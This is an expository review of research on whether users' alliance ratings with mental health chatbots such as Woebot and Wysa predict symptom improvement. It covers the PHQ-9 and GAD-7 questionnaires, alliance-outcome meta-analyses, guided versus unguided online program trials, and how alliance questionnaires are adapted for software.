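# Does Therapeutic Alliance with Chatbots Predict Mental Health Outcomes?

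## Working alliance, symptom scores and the question at issue

A mental health chatbot is a program that talks with people, usually in typed messages, to ease depression, anxiety or other distress. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. Today's chatbots run on phones, and many draw on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured treatment in which people learn to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

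Many chatbot users say the programs make them feel understood. The working alliance, or therapeutic alliance, is psychotherapy researchers' term for the collaboration between a person and whoever or whatever is helping them. On standard questionnaires, chatbot users rate this alliance about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. Developers like to cite these ratings, but whether they are evidence that the chatbots work depends on several facts that the ratings don't measure.

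### The chatbots

A rule-based chatbot matches what the user taps or types to a branch of a decision tree and returns a reply that a person wrote in advance. In a generative chatbot, a large language model composes a new reply each time. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) describes a field that has moved quickly from rule-based to generative chatbots.

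Woebot, launched in 2017, was the best-known rule-based system, and its maker reported 1.5 million users (Woebot Health, 2024). Wysa, public since 2016, started out rule-based and now also uses generative AI. It also sells sessions with human coaches (*Exploring the Role of App Features in Providing Continuity of Care*, 2026). Therabot is a generative chatbot that Michael Heinz and Nicholas Jacobson began building at Dartmouth in 2019. According to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), it was the first of its kind to show clinical results in a published trial. Kai, Clare and Slingshot AI's Ash are also generative.

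Whether a chatbot counts as scripted can depend on the year it was studied. Xu (2025), in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, followed 26 university students who used Woebot and Wysa between September 2022 and May 2023, when both ran mainly on prewritten paths plus software that sorts typed messages into categories. The two still felt different to use, because Woebot opened and steered conversations and offered preset replies, while Wysa let users lead more and accepted free text. Wysa studies from those years are therefore about a mostly scripted program, even if the app works differently now.

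Research on Woebot describes a product that the public can no longer use. The company retired its consumer app on June 30, 2025, as it had announced in April (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025). *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that the founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting US Food and Drug Administration requirements.

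### Bond, task and goal

The idea of an alliance between patient and therapist comes from psychoanalysis, and Fluckiger et al. (2018) trace it to Freud. It is usually divided into three parts, following the psychologist Edward Bordin. In *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, Bordin (1979) argued that every kind of psychotherapy contains an alliance made up of agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and a bond.

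To see the difference, suppose a woman who dreads a weekly meeting at work opens a chatbot app and has a session like those with Woebot. *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health* (2026) reports that these typically lasted five to ten minutes and began with a mood check-in, followed by a guided exercise.

A chatbot asks a user what she would like to change, and she says she wants to worry less before meetings. Goal agreement is high if their later conversations focus on that, and low if they keep turning to her sleep habits instead.

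Next the chatbot asks her to write down the thought that bothers her most, that her colleagues will find out she is incompetent, and to list the evidence for and against it. Task agreement is how much she thinks this exercise is a sensible way to address her dread. Bordin expected a task to work only as well as the therapist could connect it to the patient's own sense of what was wrong.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot after a bad day that her meeting was awful, and the chatbot replies that this sounds exhausting and that it took courage to go. If she comes away feeling respected and cared for, her bond with the chatbot is strong.

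A user can have one part of the alliance without the others. Many people might enjoy a chatbot's company but think its exercises are a waste of time. Bordin also expected the kind of bond to depend on what the therapist does. Giving a patient a form for recording daily behavior would build a different bond from sharing personal feelings, though not necessarily a stronger or weaker one. Woebot did some of both, assigning exercises and, by Xu's account, talking about itself.

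Bordin also proposed that the effectiveness of a therapy depends "in part, if not entirely" on the strength of the alliance. He acknowledged that he had little direct evidence for this, all of it from therapy in the psychoanalytic tradition. He meant the claim as a proposal for research, and many studies followed.

### Measuring whether people get better

In most chatbot studies, "outcome" means a score on a short questionnaire that people fill in about themselves. Two of these turn up constantly.

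The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) measures depression with nine items, one for each symptom in the standard psychiatric definition, including low mood, loss of interest and thoughts of being better off dead. Respondents rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 are the lower limits for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. The developers chose these cutoffs partly because clinicians could remember them easily.

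A score of 10 is also the usual cutoff for probable depression. In *The PHQ-9* (2001), Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams tested this cutoff by having mental health professionals interview 580 patients without knowing their scores. The cutoff correctly classified 88% of the patients with major depression and 88% of those without it. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (2025) summarizes a later analysis of 44,503 people that put both figures at 85%. That is good for a form that takes a couple of minutes, but it falls well short of a diagnosis. Major depression was uncommon in the original sample, so only 36 of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more had it.

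The GAD-7 (Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale) works the same way for anxiety. Its seven items cover symptoms such as nervousness, trouble relaxing and uncontrollable worry. Totals run from 0 to 21, and the cutoff is again 10. Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006), in *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, found that the scale identified 89% of patients with the disorder at that cutoff and correctly ruled it out in 82% of those without it. They left the question of how well the scale tracks change to later treatment studies.

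Researchers validated both forms with fixed wording and question order. Some generative chatbots now ask the questions in conversation and may rephrase them. Golden and Aboujaoude argue that scores collected this way should be considered provisional until someone shows that they match scores from the standard version.

Symptom scores can fall even if a chatbot did not help, because people tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many would feel better a month later anyway. Researchers therefore use randomized trials, in which they assign people by chance to receive the treatment or not and then compare the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average. The untreated group is often a waitlist control, whose members get the treatment only after the study ends, as in the Therabot trial of 210 adults. A waitlist accounts for improvement that would have come with time.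 But Golden and Aboujaoude point out that it cannot separate the effect of the treatment from the effects of expecting to improve and of receiving attention, because people on the list get neither.

### What a correlation of 0.2 means

Most of the evidence on alliance consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no linear relation. In an imaginary example, five users rate their alliance with a chatbot from 1 to 5, and their PHQ-9 scores then fall by different amounts. The average rating is 3, and the average fall is 3 points.

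| User | Alliance | Fall in PHQ-9 | Alliance minus average | Fall minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| E | 5 | 3 | +2 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 2. The squared differences in alliance add up to 10, and so do the squared differences in improvement. The correlation is the first sum divided by the square root of the other two multiplied together, which is 2 / √(10 × 10) = 0.2.

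Without the alliance ratings, the best guess for each person's improvement is the average, 3 points, and the squared errors total 10. With the ratings, the best straight-line rule is to start from 3 and add 0.2 for every point of alliance above average, or subtract 0.2 for every point below. The guesses become 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4, and the squared errors total 9.6. Using the ratings reduces the total by 0.4 out of 10, or 4%. Statisticians call this the share of variance explained, and it always equals the square of the correlation, here 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

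A correlation of 0.2 is small but not negligible. In a large group whose scores follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 people with an above-average alliance would improve more than average, compared with 44 of every 100 people with a below-average alliance. For comparison, Kroenke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between PHQ-9 scores and the number of recent visits to a doctor, and Spitzer and colleagues found one of 0.75 between the GAD-7 and a depression scale almost identical to the PHQ-9.

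The sign of a correlation between alliance and outcome depends on how each is scored. Higher PHQ-9 scores mean more severe depression, so when a stronger alliance goes with better outcomes, alliance correlates negatively with the final score but positively with the fall in score. At least one alliance questionnaire for digital tools also gives lower scores for a stronger alliance. From here on, a positive association means that a stronger alliance goes with better outcomes, whatever the sign in the original paper.

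### The argument

The case for taking alliance ratings as good news about a chatbot seldom appears in full. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Users rate their alliance with chatbots as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists.
2. In human therapy, alliance predicts outcome.
3. The rating means the same thing when the partner is software.
4. So chatbots that earn high ratings help people.

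Companies have stated the first premise outright. The Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* lists a bond "comparable to that achieved between patients and human therapists" among the product's merits. For the second premise, Xu cites a meta-analysis of nearly 300 studies that found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome, which means alliance accounts for about 8% of the variance in outcomes.

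The third premise is usually unstated. Bordin gives it some support, since he thought an alliance could form between any person seeking change and any "change agent," including teachers, parents and the leaders of community groups. But his examples were all people, and in 1979 he had no reason to ask what it would mean to feel respected by a program.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. It needs at least two more claims.

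One assumption is that alliance predicts outcome among chatbot users. An association found in patients with human therapists may not carry over to them, even if the same alliance rating reflects the same feeling in both settings. A therapist can use a patient's trust to push for something difficult, or notice that the patient has stopped doing the exercises. Users may trust a scripted program just as much, but the program may be able to do much less with that trust. Only studies that record both alliance and later symptoms in the same chatbot users can settle this, and they are scarce. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) reviewed 14 studies and marked alliance as unreported in 12.

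The other missing claim is that a stronger alliance causes people to get better. The correlation would be the same if User D in the table had started sleeping well in the first week for unrelated reasons, credited the chatbot and rated it a 4.

The table also shows how little we can learn from a correlation about whether a chatbot helps at all. If everyone's improvement were 3 points lower, two users would get better, two would get worse, one would stay the same, and the average benefit would be zero. The correlation would still be 0.2, because it only compares users with one another. Conversely, a chatbot that helped everyone by the same amount would produce no correlation between alliance and improvement.

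A randomized trial against a waitlist tests whether a chatbot helps on average, but leaves open whether a stronger alliance causes better outcomes. Participants are assigned to the chatbot at random, but how much they come to like and trust it is not randomized, and people on the waitlist have no chatbot to rate.

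## What alliance predicts in human therapy and online programs

Researchers have correlated alliance ratings with therapy outcomes since the late 1970s, and the average correlation has barely changed. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, combined 295 independent samples totaling more than 30,000 face-to-face patients. The average correlation was 0.278, the figure that Xu cites, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.256 to 0.299. A 2011 synthesis of 190 samples by some of the same researchers had produced the same average to three decimal places. Only 2% of the samples had a negative correlation.

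### How the 0.278 was put together

Most of the studies measured alliance or outcome in more than one way, so they reported several correlations. If patients and therapists both rate the alliance, for example, and the researchers compare each set of ratings with a depression scale and an anxiety scale, the same patients produce four correlations, which will tend to be similar. The 295 samples yielded 1,465 correlations, and a simple average would have given too much weight to studies with many questionnaires. Flückiger and colleagues instead used a three-level model, which accounts for the similarity by grouping correlations by outcome and outcomes by study. The model also lets the true correlation differ between studies, and 0.278 is the estimated average. In the subgroup analyses, this adjustment lowers the figures a little, which is why most of the subgroup correlations below are under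 0.278.

Individual studies vary widely around this average. Flückiger and colleagues estimated that about 71% of the variation reflected real differences between studies, with the rest due to chance in who took part. In one trial of CBT for depression with 290 patients, alliance and outcome were unrelated. In a trial of two therapies for chronic depression with 224 patients, the correlation was 0.45. Results may vary partly because researchers don't agree on how to measure alliance. The studies used 39 instruments, and even the four best-established ones share less than half of their variance. A single chatbot study that found a correlation of 0.05 or 0.45 would therefore fall within the range of results from studies of human therapists.

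Researchers sometimes leave disappointing results unpublished, which would inflate the average correlation. Small studies are the most likely to go missing this way, so a chart of correlations against study precision would look lopsided, with few small studies showing low correlations. Flückiger and colleagues found no such gap, and their collection already included 53 unpublished samples. They also calculated that it would take more than 1,000 missing studies to bring the average down to zero.

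The correlation between alliance and outcome varied little by type of therapy, study design, or who rated the alliance. It ranged from 0.20 in cognitive behavioral therapy to 0.28 in interpersonal therapy, a difference that chance could explain. Randomized trials (0.24) and other designs (0.25) gave almost the same result, and patients' ratings predicted outcomes about as well (0.25) as therapists' (0.22). The correlation was clearly weaker among patients treated for substance use (0.14) or eating disorders (0.15) than among those treated for depression (0.26) or anxiety (0.24). It was also weaker when the outcome was dropping out of treatment (0.18) than when it was a score on a common depression questionnaire (0.28).

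The timing of the rating mattered more. Patients' ratings of the alliance in the first five sessions correlated with outcome at 0.22, which is about 5% of the variance in outcomes. Their ratings within three sessions of the end correlated at 0.30, or about 9% of the variance. But a late rating is hardly a prediction, since most of the improvement has already happened by then and the patient knows about it. So 0.22 is the better human-therapy benchmark for whether an early rating predicts who will get better.

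### Which comes first

The stronger result for late ratings fits DeRubeis and Feeley's 1990 suggestion that alliance might be largely a by-product of how ill patients are at the start and how much they improve early on. If so, patients would be like User D in the earlier example, who slept better for unrelated reasons and credited the chatbot.

One way to check is with partial correlations, which hold other variables constant. Flückiger and colleagues found 66 studies that reported the correlation both with and without adjustment, usually for patients' condition at the start and sometimes for early change in symptoms. Adjustment lowered the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.22, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So early differences among patients do not seem to account for most of the association. However, each study could adjust only for variables that its researchers had measured.

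A more direct test is to follow alliance and symptoms from one session to the next. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020) did this in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*. They used the original data on 5,350 patients from 17 studies in nine countries and looked at the first seven sessions. Patients typically reported their symptoms just before each session and rated the alliance just after it.

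Most of the research behind the 0.278 compares patients with one another to see whether those with a better alliance do better. That comparison also reflects lasting differences between people, such as a tendency to give everyone high marks. The 2020 analysis removed those differences by comparing each patient with herself. It tested whether a session in which she rated the alliance above her own average was followed by a week with fewer symptoms than usual for her.

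Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues found that alliance and symptoms influenced each other. When a patient rated the alliance one standard deviation above her usual level, her symptoms at the next session were 0.065 standard deviations better than usual, after adjusting for her previous symptoms. When she arrived with symptoms one standard deviation better than usual, she rated the alliance 0.148 standard deviations higher at the end of that session, after adjusting for her previous rating.

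The researchers warn against concluding that symptoms affect alliance twice as much as alliance affects symptoms, because the two effects were measured over very different time gaps. About 50 minutes pass between a patient's symptom report and her alliance rating, while about a week passes between the alliance rating and the next symptom report, so any effect of alliance on symptoms has more time to fade.

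They describe the pattern as an upward spiral, in which a better alliance brings relief and relief improves the alliance. By their own averages, the spiral is weak. An alliance rating one standard deviation higher goes with 0.065 standard deviations more symptom relief, which would raise the next alliance rating by about 0.01 standard deviations (0.065 × 0.148). Alliance ratings also hardly carried over from one session to the next (0.044, not statistically significant). These figures describe changes around each patient's average, so they could miss a slow improvement over months. The effect of alliance on later symptoms was a little larger in patients who generally rated the alliance highly, and smaller in those with more severe symptoms.

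Comparing patients with themselves does not rule out every other explanation. A good week at work could improve both a patient's mood and her opinion of her therapist, and the same patient rates both her symptoms and the alliance. Researchers also cannot ethically assign patients to a bad relationship to test its effect. Still, the session-by-session results make it seem unlikely that alliance is only a by-product of feeling better, and just as unlikely that the whole correlation of 0.278 is the effect of alliance on symptoms.

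### Online programs

Psychologists put treatments on the web long before generative chatbots existed. In a typical program, often based on CBT, people read or watch lessons and do written exercises for two or three months. Guided programs add a human helper, who might send a weekly email or make a phone call. In unguided programs, people work alone.

In 2018, Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.275 between alliance and outcome across 23 online samples with 1,178 people. This was nearly identical to the face-to-face result, although many researchers had expected alliance to matter less online. The online samples included therapy by phone, email and video call as well as web programs. *The Alliance-Outcome Relation in Internet-Based Interventions for Psychological Disorders* (Probst, Berger and Flückiger, 2019) reported a correlation of 0.25, but it adds little independent confirmation.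 It also had 18 studies and 23 samples, with 1,177 people, so it almost certainly covers the same research.

Later syntheses found somewhat lower correlations. Kaiser, Hanschmidt and Kersting (2021), in *The association between therapeutic alliance and outcome in internet-based psychological interventions*, found a correlation of 0.20 across 20 studies, and it was again higher when people rated the alliance at the end. The largest synthesis so far, *Alliance in internet-based interventions* (*Journal of Consulting and Clinical Psychology*, April 2026), found an average correlation of 0.21 across 40 samples with 2,864 participants. The correlation did not differ reliably by diagnosis, type of therapy, country or face-to-face contact, but these comparisons were exploratory.

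The evidence does not show that the correlation between alliance and outcome weakens as human contact decreases. *The association between quality of therapeutic alliance and treatment outcomes in teletherapy* (2024) pools 34 samples of patients who talked with a therapist by phone or video, 4,862 people in all. These patients had far more human contact than most users of web programs, yet the average correlation was only 0.15. The confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.24, so the true correlation could be as high as the one for web programs, but nothing suggests that it is higher.

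### With and without a human guide

Unguided programs are the closest comparison for chatbots, because in both cases software delivers the treatment without a therapist. But the pooled figures provide little evidence about them. *The Association of Therapeutic Alliance With Long-Term Outcome* (Gómez Penedo, Babl and colleagues, 2020) reports that 15 of the 18 online studies in the 2018 meta-analysis were of guided programs. *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance* (Luo, Bugatti and colleagues, 2022) notes that the 2021 synthesis did not compare guided programs with unguided ones. The best evidence comes from three trials that randomly assigned people to the same program with or without a guide.

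*Working alliance and its link to guidance in an internet-based intervention* (Haaf, Schefft and colleagues, 2024) studied Selfapy, a 12-week German CBT-based program for depression. Half of the 301 participants also had weekly phone calls with a psychotherapist in training. They averaged eight calls of 22 minutes each, which is a lot of guidance for this field. Halfway through and at the end, everyone filled in the Working Alliance Inventory, Short Revised (WAI-SR), a 12-item questionnaire scored from 1 to 5.

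*Working alliance and adherence mediate the effect of guidance* (Bur, Bielinski and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison with 302 adults and an eight-week program that teaches problem-solving. Guided participants got a weekly email with feedback and encouragement. Participants rated the alliance after two and eight weeks, using a version of the inventory adapted for online programs.

Both teams correlated these ratings with the fall in depression by the end of the program, holding depression at the start constant:

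| Trial | When participants rated the alliance | Guided | Unguided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haaf and colleagues | Week 6 of 12 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Haaf and colleagues | Week 12 of 12 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Bur and colleagues | Week 2 of 8 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Bur and colleagues | Week 8 of 8 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

At the end of the Selfapy trial, alliance correlated with outcome at 0.25 in the group with phone support and 0.15 in the unguided group. The unguided correlation was not statistically significant, although its task component was, at 0.18. With about 150 people in each group, the gap between 0.25 and 0.15 is well within the range of chance, so it is weak evidence that alliance predicts outcome better with human support. In both trials, early ratings predicted outcome slightly better in the unguided group, but those gaps are no more reliable.

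The Selfapy ratings from week six did not significantly predict any outcome in either group, at the end of treatment or three months later. The rating had some predictive value only when people gave it after they knew how the program had turned out for them. Bur and colleagues found a significant correlation between outcomes and ratings from the second week, so their trial is the better evidence that people's early opinion of an unguided program helps predict how they will do. Their correlation of 0.26 is slightly above the benchmark for early alliance ratings in face-to-face therapy.

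The two trials also differ on whether the group with the better alliance improved more. In both, guided participants rated the alliance higher at the end than unguided participants did. Bur and colleagues' guided group also improved more. In the Selfapy trial, the average alliance rating at the end was 3.54 in the guided group and 3.23 in the unguided group, but depression scores fell by about the same amount in both. So a feature can raise alliance ratings without making a treatment noticeably more effective, even when people who give higher ratings tend to do better than others in their group.

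Luo and colleagues compared a seven-week CBT program called MyCompass with and without guidance from a clinician. The participants were 145 adults with mild distress, nearly all of them college graduates. One group worked alone, another exchanged text messages with a clinician, and a third exchanged recorded video messages with one. Every week participants rated four statements about the program, such as "I feel friendly toward the program."

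Initial alliance was about the same in all three groups, but alliance predicted outcomes consistently only in the video group. In that group, people with higher initial alliance had less depression and functioned better a month after the program ended, and people whose alliance grew faster worried less. In the text-message group, alliance did not predict any outcome. In the unguided group, faster growth in alliance was associated with less worry at the end of the program, but the association was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and was gone a month later.

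Luo and colleagues' study is too small to establish their suggestion that people may need to see a face before a good relationship helps them. The text and video groups had 44 people each. The researchers ran 36 tests, of which about two would come out significant by chance. Five did, four of them in the video group. A significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in another also doesn't show that the groups differ. In both the video group and the group without guidance, faster growth in alliance went with less worry at the end of the program, by 2.85 and 1.8 points respectively for each extra point of weekly growth.

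The three trials suggest that alliance can predict outcome without a human guide, though the association ranged from none to about as strong as in ordinary therapy. The trials do not establish that the association is weaker without a guide. The unguided participants were also not entirely on their own. Unguided Selfapy users could send questions about the program through a chat function, and they wrote longer messages than guided users did, perhaps to make up for the missing calls. Bur and colleagues asked participants about their bond with the "treatment providers," which included people they had dealt with before the program began. Chatbot users may have no such contact, but unlike users of web lessons, they get a reply to every message.

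### Task agreement and bond

Task agreement predicted outcome better than bond did. In *Alliance in internet-based interventions*, the correlation with outcome was 0.25 for task agreement, 0.19 for goal agreement and 0.12 for bond. The gap was similar in the earlier synthesis by Probst and colleagues, with correlations of 0.28 for task agreement and 0.16 for bond.

Task agreement thus accounts for about 6% of the variance in outcomes, and bond for a little over 1%. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, about 58 of every 100 people with above-average task agreement would improve more than average. Among people with an above-average bond, about 54 of every 100 would, which is close to the 50 expected by chance.

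Gómez Penedo and colleagues found an even sharper contrast among 223 people with moderate depression who used Deprexis, a program that includes simulated dialogues, and received weekly emails from a human supporter. At the end, participants rated how much they agreed with the program's tasks and goals and how strong their bond with the supporter was. Each extra point of agreement went with a PHQ-9 score 1.74 points lower nine months later. A stronger bond went with slightly higher depression scores, but this relation was not significant. Participants had nevertheless rated the bond higher, at an average of 3.56 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for tasks and goals.

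This matters for chatbots because people tend to praise their warmth. In its case study of Woebot, the Digital Medicine Society singles out the bond that users form, which is the part of the alliance that has been the weakest predictor of improvement in online programs. An overall alliance score can hide which part of the alliance is strong. Two programs could both average 3.5, one because users find it kind and the other because they think its exercises address their problem. Based on the evidence from web programs, the second score would be a better sign that users will improve.

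Bond may matter more than these results suggest. In most of this research, people rated their bond with someone who wrote them short emails, or with a program that couldn't hold a conversation, so there may not have been much of a bond to measure. Bond was a better predictor when people had richer human contact. Among Selfapy users with weekly phone calls, bond at the end of treatment predicted improvement three months later as well as task agreement did (0.23 for both). Among users without the calls, the figures were 0.13 for bond and 0.24 for task agreement. However, more than half of the participants had dropped out of the study by the three-month follow-up, so the researchers had to estimate many of the scores.

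Task agreement's stronger link to outcomes may also be partly an artifact of the questions. One task item on the WAI-SR, "What I do in therapy opens up new perspectives on my problem," is close to a rating of whether the treatment is helping. In the Deprexis study, people rated their agreement only after the program ended. Higher ratings were associated with lower depression nine months later but did not predict further change during those months, as one would expect if people who already felt better at the end rated the program's methods more highly.

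## What alliance questionnaires measure when the partner is a chatbot

Psychologists wrote the standard alliance questionnaires for patients to rate human therapists. To use them with chatbots, researchers have changed anything from a single word to most of the items, so two studies that report an "alliance score" may have measured rather different things.

### Swapping in the chatbot's name

The simplest adaptation of the WAI-SR only replaces "therapist" with the chatbot's name. Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021) used this version with 36,070 Woebot users in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) used it with 1,205 Wysa users in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026) used it in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*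 with users of Clare, which people can phone or text.

The WAI-SR has four items for each part of the alliance. Suppose the woman who dreads her weekly meeting fills it in after two weeks with a chatbot. She finds the chatbot kind, but listing the evidence for and against her thoughts strikes her as pointless. With the items paraphrased, her ratings might look like this:

| Part | Statement | Her rating |
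|---|---|---|
| Bond | The chatbot likes me | 5 |
| Bond | We respect each other | 5 |
| Bond | The chatbot appreciates me | 5 |
| Bond | It cares about me even when I do things it disapproves of | 4 |
| Goal | We set goals together | 3 |
| Goal | We are working toward goals we both agreed on | 4 |
| Goal | We agree on what I should work on | 4 |
| Goal | We both understand which changes would be good for me | 4 |
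| Task | The sessions make it clearer how I could change | 2 |
| Task | The work gives me new ways of looking at my problem | 3 |
| Task | What I do here will help me make the changes I want | 2 |
| Task | This is the right way to work on my problem | 2 |

Her four ratings on each subscale average 4.75 for bond (19 / 4), 3.75 for goals (15 / 4) and 2.25 for tasks (9 / 4). The total score is the average of all twelve ratings, 43 / 12 = 3.58, which Schäfer and colleagues would count as a high alliance even though she has little faith in the exercises. Without the bond items, her average would be 3.0.

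Real users show a milder version of this pattern. Woebot users agreed most with the statement that they and Woebot respect each other (4.20 on average) and least with the statement that the sessions had made it clearer how they could change (2.53). Wysa users rated the same two items highest and lowest (4.40 and 2.92). The twelve item averages for the two apps correlate at 0.94, even though the apps ran their conversations differently, so the questions may shape the ratings as much as the chatbot does. Both teams also collected the ratings within five days of first use, which is early for users to judge whether the sessions have shown them how to change.

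In both studies, the chatbot itself asked the questions. Woebot users had to tell Woebot whether they thought it liked them, and some may have answered more favorably out of politeness.

### Questionnaires rewritten for software

The Working Alliance Inventory for Guided Internet Interventions (WAI-I), which Gómez Penedo and colleagues used in their Deprexis study, has task and goal items about the program and bond items about the psychologist who supports the user. A fully automated app has no such psychologist. In *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*, Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026) studied CanRelax, a relaxation app for people with cancer that includes weekly coaching from a scripted agent called Lumy. They put the app's name in the task and goal items and Lumy's name in the bond items, and they acknowledge that rating two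 things may not be the same as rating an alliance with one partner. A WAI-I bond score can refer to a psychologist, to a chatbot or, in *Development of Therapeutic Alliance and Social Presence in a Digital Intervention*, to the "mindfulness guides" of a program for young people with concussion.

In *Assessing Therapeutic Alliance in the Context of mHealth Interventions*, Berry, Salter and colleagues (2018) adapted the Agnew Relationship Measure, a 28-item questionnaire about human therapists that covers bond, partnership, confidence, openness and client initiative. They replaced "therapist" with "app" and asked 14 patients from early psychosis services and 10 mental health staff how relevant each item was. Many felt the items treated the app too much like a person. All 19 people who rated the item about having confidence in the app called it quite or highly relevant, but only 8 of 19 said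 the same of the item about the app seeming bored or impatient.

To make the 25-item Mobile Agnew Relationship Measure (mARM), Berry and colleagues kept 8 items from the original questionnaire, reworded 16, dropped 4 and added one, that the app is like having a member of the care team in one's pocket. Users rate each statement from 1 to 7. The team developed the mARM with users of an app that couldn't answer questions, as one of them complained, and deliberately made the items less human. Schäfer and colleagues later gave it to users of the chatbot Clare and changed "the app" to "Clare," which restores some of the human quality that Berry and colleagues had removed.

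In *Digital mental health apps and the therapeutic alliance*, Henson, Wisniewski and colleagues (2019) proposed a shorter questionnaire, the Digital Working Alliance Inventory (D-WAI), with two items for each part of the alliance. *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance and Human-Computer Interaction* lists all six items. The bond items are about whether the app encourages users to make progress and supports them in overcoming challenges, not whether users feel liked or cared for. One task item is that the app is easy to use, which has no counterpart in the WAI-SR.

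Descriptions of the D-WAI differ on whether a high or low score means a stronger alliance. In the version Xu describes, 1 means "strongly agree," so a lower score means a stronger alliance. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) used a Dutch translation with Belgians who turn to ChatGPT and similar chatbots for support. In that version, 1 meant "strongly disagree," and the six ratings were added to give a total from 6 to 42, with higher totals meaning a stronger alliance.

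Researchers evaluated two of the generative chatbots, Kai and Ash, with measures from outside this family of questionnaires. They adapted 15 items from the Counselor Rating Scale for Kai and used a single item about goals for Ash. The Ash item doesn't measure bond or tasks, and with only one item, researchers can't check whether people answer similar questions consistently.

### Agreeing on goals with a program

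Four of the twelve WAI-SR items are about goals that user and chatbot share, but a scripted chatbot has no goals of its own. A user who reports sharing goals with Woebot may be agreeing with the goals of the people who wrote its script. Participants in Berry and colleagues' study particularly criticized the idea of agreeing on a goal with an app, but their ratings were less clear-cut. Thirteen of 19 rated the item about agreeing with the app on how to work together as quite or highly relevant, compared with 14 for the item about feeling friendly toward the app, which the team cites as one that worked.

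Users of Woebot and Wysa gave lower ratings to the statement that they and the chatbot collaborate on setting goals (2.88 for Woebot, 3.38 for Wysa) than to the statement that they are working toward mutually agreed goals (3.54 and 3.77). Perhaps people can recognize their own goals in a program without believing that it helped choose them.

One WAI-I item, on whether the program's goals are important to the user, fits this reading better. It is a sensible item for software, but a user could also agree with it about a self-help book. It leaves out negotiation. A therapist may think that a patient has picked the wrong goal and tell her so, which makes any agreement they then reach more meaningful. CanRelax users set their own target for the number of exercises every two weeks, so there was little to disagree about on that point. Generative chatbots may make agreement easier still, since Bernaerts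 and colleagues describe them as prone to affirming whatever users feel and do. A chatbot that accepts any goal could get the highest score for goal agreement even when the goal is a poor one, such as never attending a meeting again.

The bond items have a similar problem. A patient who believes that her therapist likes her may be right or wrong. Woebot's warm messages were prewritten, and its scripts reminded users that it was not a real person, yet users rated the statement that Woebot likes them 3.89 on average. Some may have believed it, while others may have been playing along or meant only that the messages were friendly. The ratings don't show which. Staff in Berry and colleagues' study suggested writing that an app "seems" supportive rather than that it "is." Participants had less trouble with items about their own feelings than with items about the app's.

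### Satisfaction and ease of use

An alliance score might also measure little more than what users think of the app as a product. This concern applies most to the D-WAI, which includes an item on ease of use. *Engagement With Meditation Apps* reports how consistently people answered the D-WAI, using Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers to a set of items are related. Alpha normally falls between 0 and 1, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7. It was 0.85 for the whole questionnaire but only 0.40 for the two task items, probably because they measure different things, since an app can be very easy to use without helping at all.

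In *Working Alliance Inventory for Online Interventions-Short Form (WAI-TECH-SF)*, 193 patients with depression rated their alliance with an online program that was part of their therapy. Their ratings predicted both symptom change and satisfaction with treatment. A good alliance may make people more satisfied, or the questionnaire may partly measure satisfaction itself. Alliance ratings were also related to expectations in the CanRelax study, where people who expected more from the app before they used it gave higher ratings afterward.

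Berry and colleagues point out that some overlap between alliance and satisfaction is unavoidable, because hardly anyone forms an alliance with an app they consider bad. They recommend testing whether the mARM predicts outcomes better than an ordinary satisfaction survey. If it doesn't, there is little reason to speak of an alliance.

### Whether the items work as intended

Researchers don't agree on how many things these questionnaires measure. They study this with factor analysis, which estimates how many underlying traits would explain the pattern of answers. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* justifies using the WAI-SR by citing research that found three factors, as Bordin's theory would predict, but that research is on psychotherapy. For online programs, Gómez Penedo and colleagues describe two factors in the WAI-I, with tasks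 and goals merged, and the WAI-TECH-SF has only one.

Darcy and colleagues had more than enough Woebot users for a factor analysis but reported only the questionnaire's alpha, which was 0.89. A high alpha shows that people answer the items consistently, but not what the items measure, because twelve rewordings of "I like this app" would probably have an equally high alpha.

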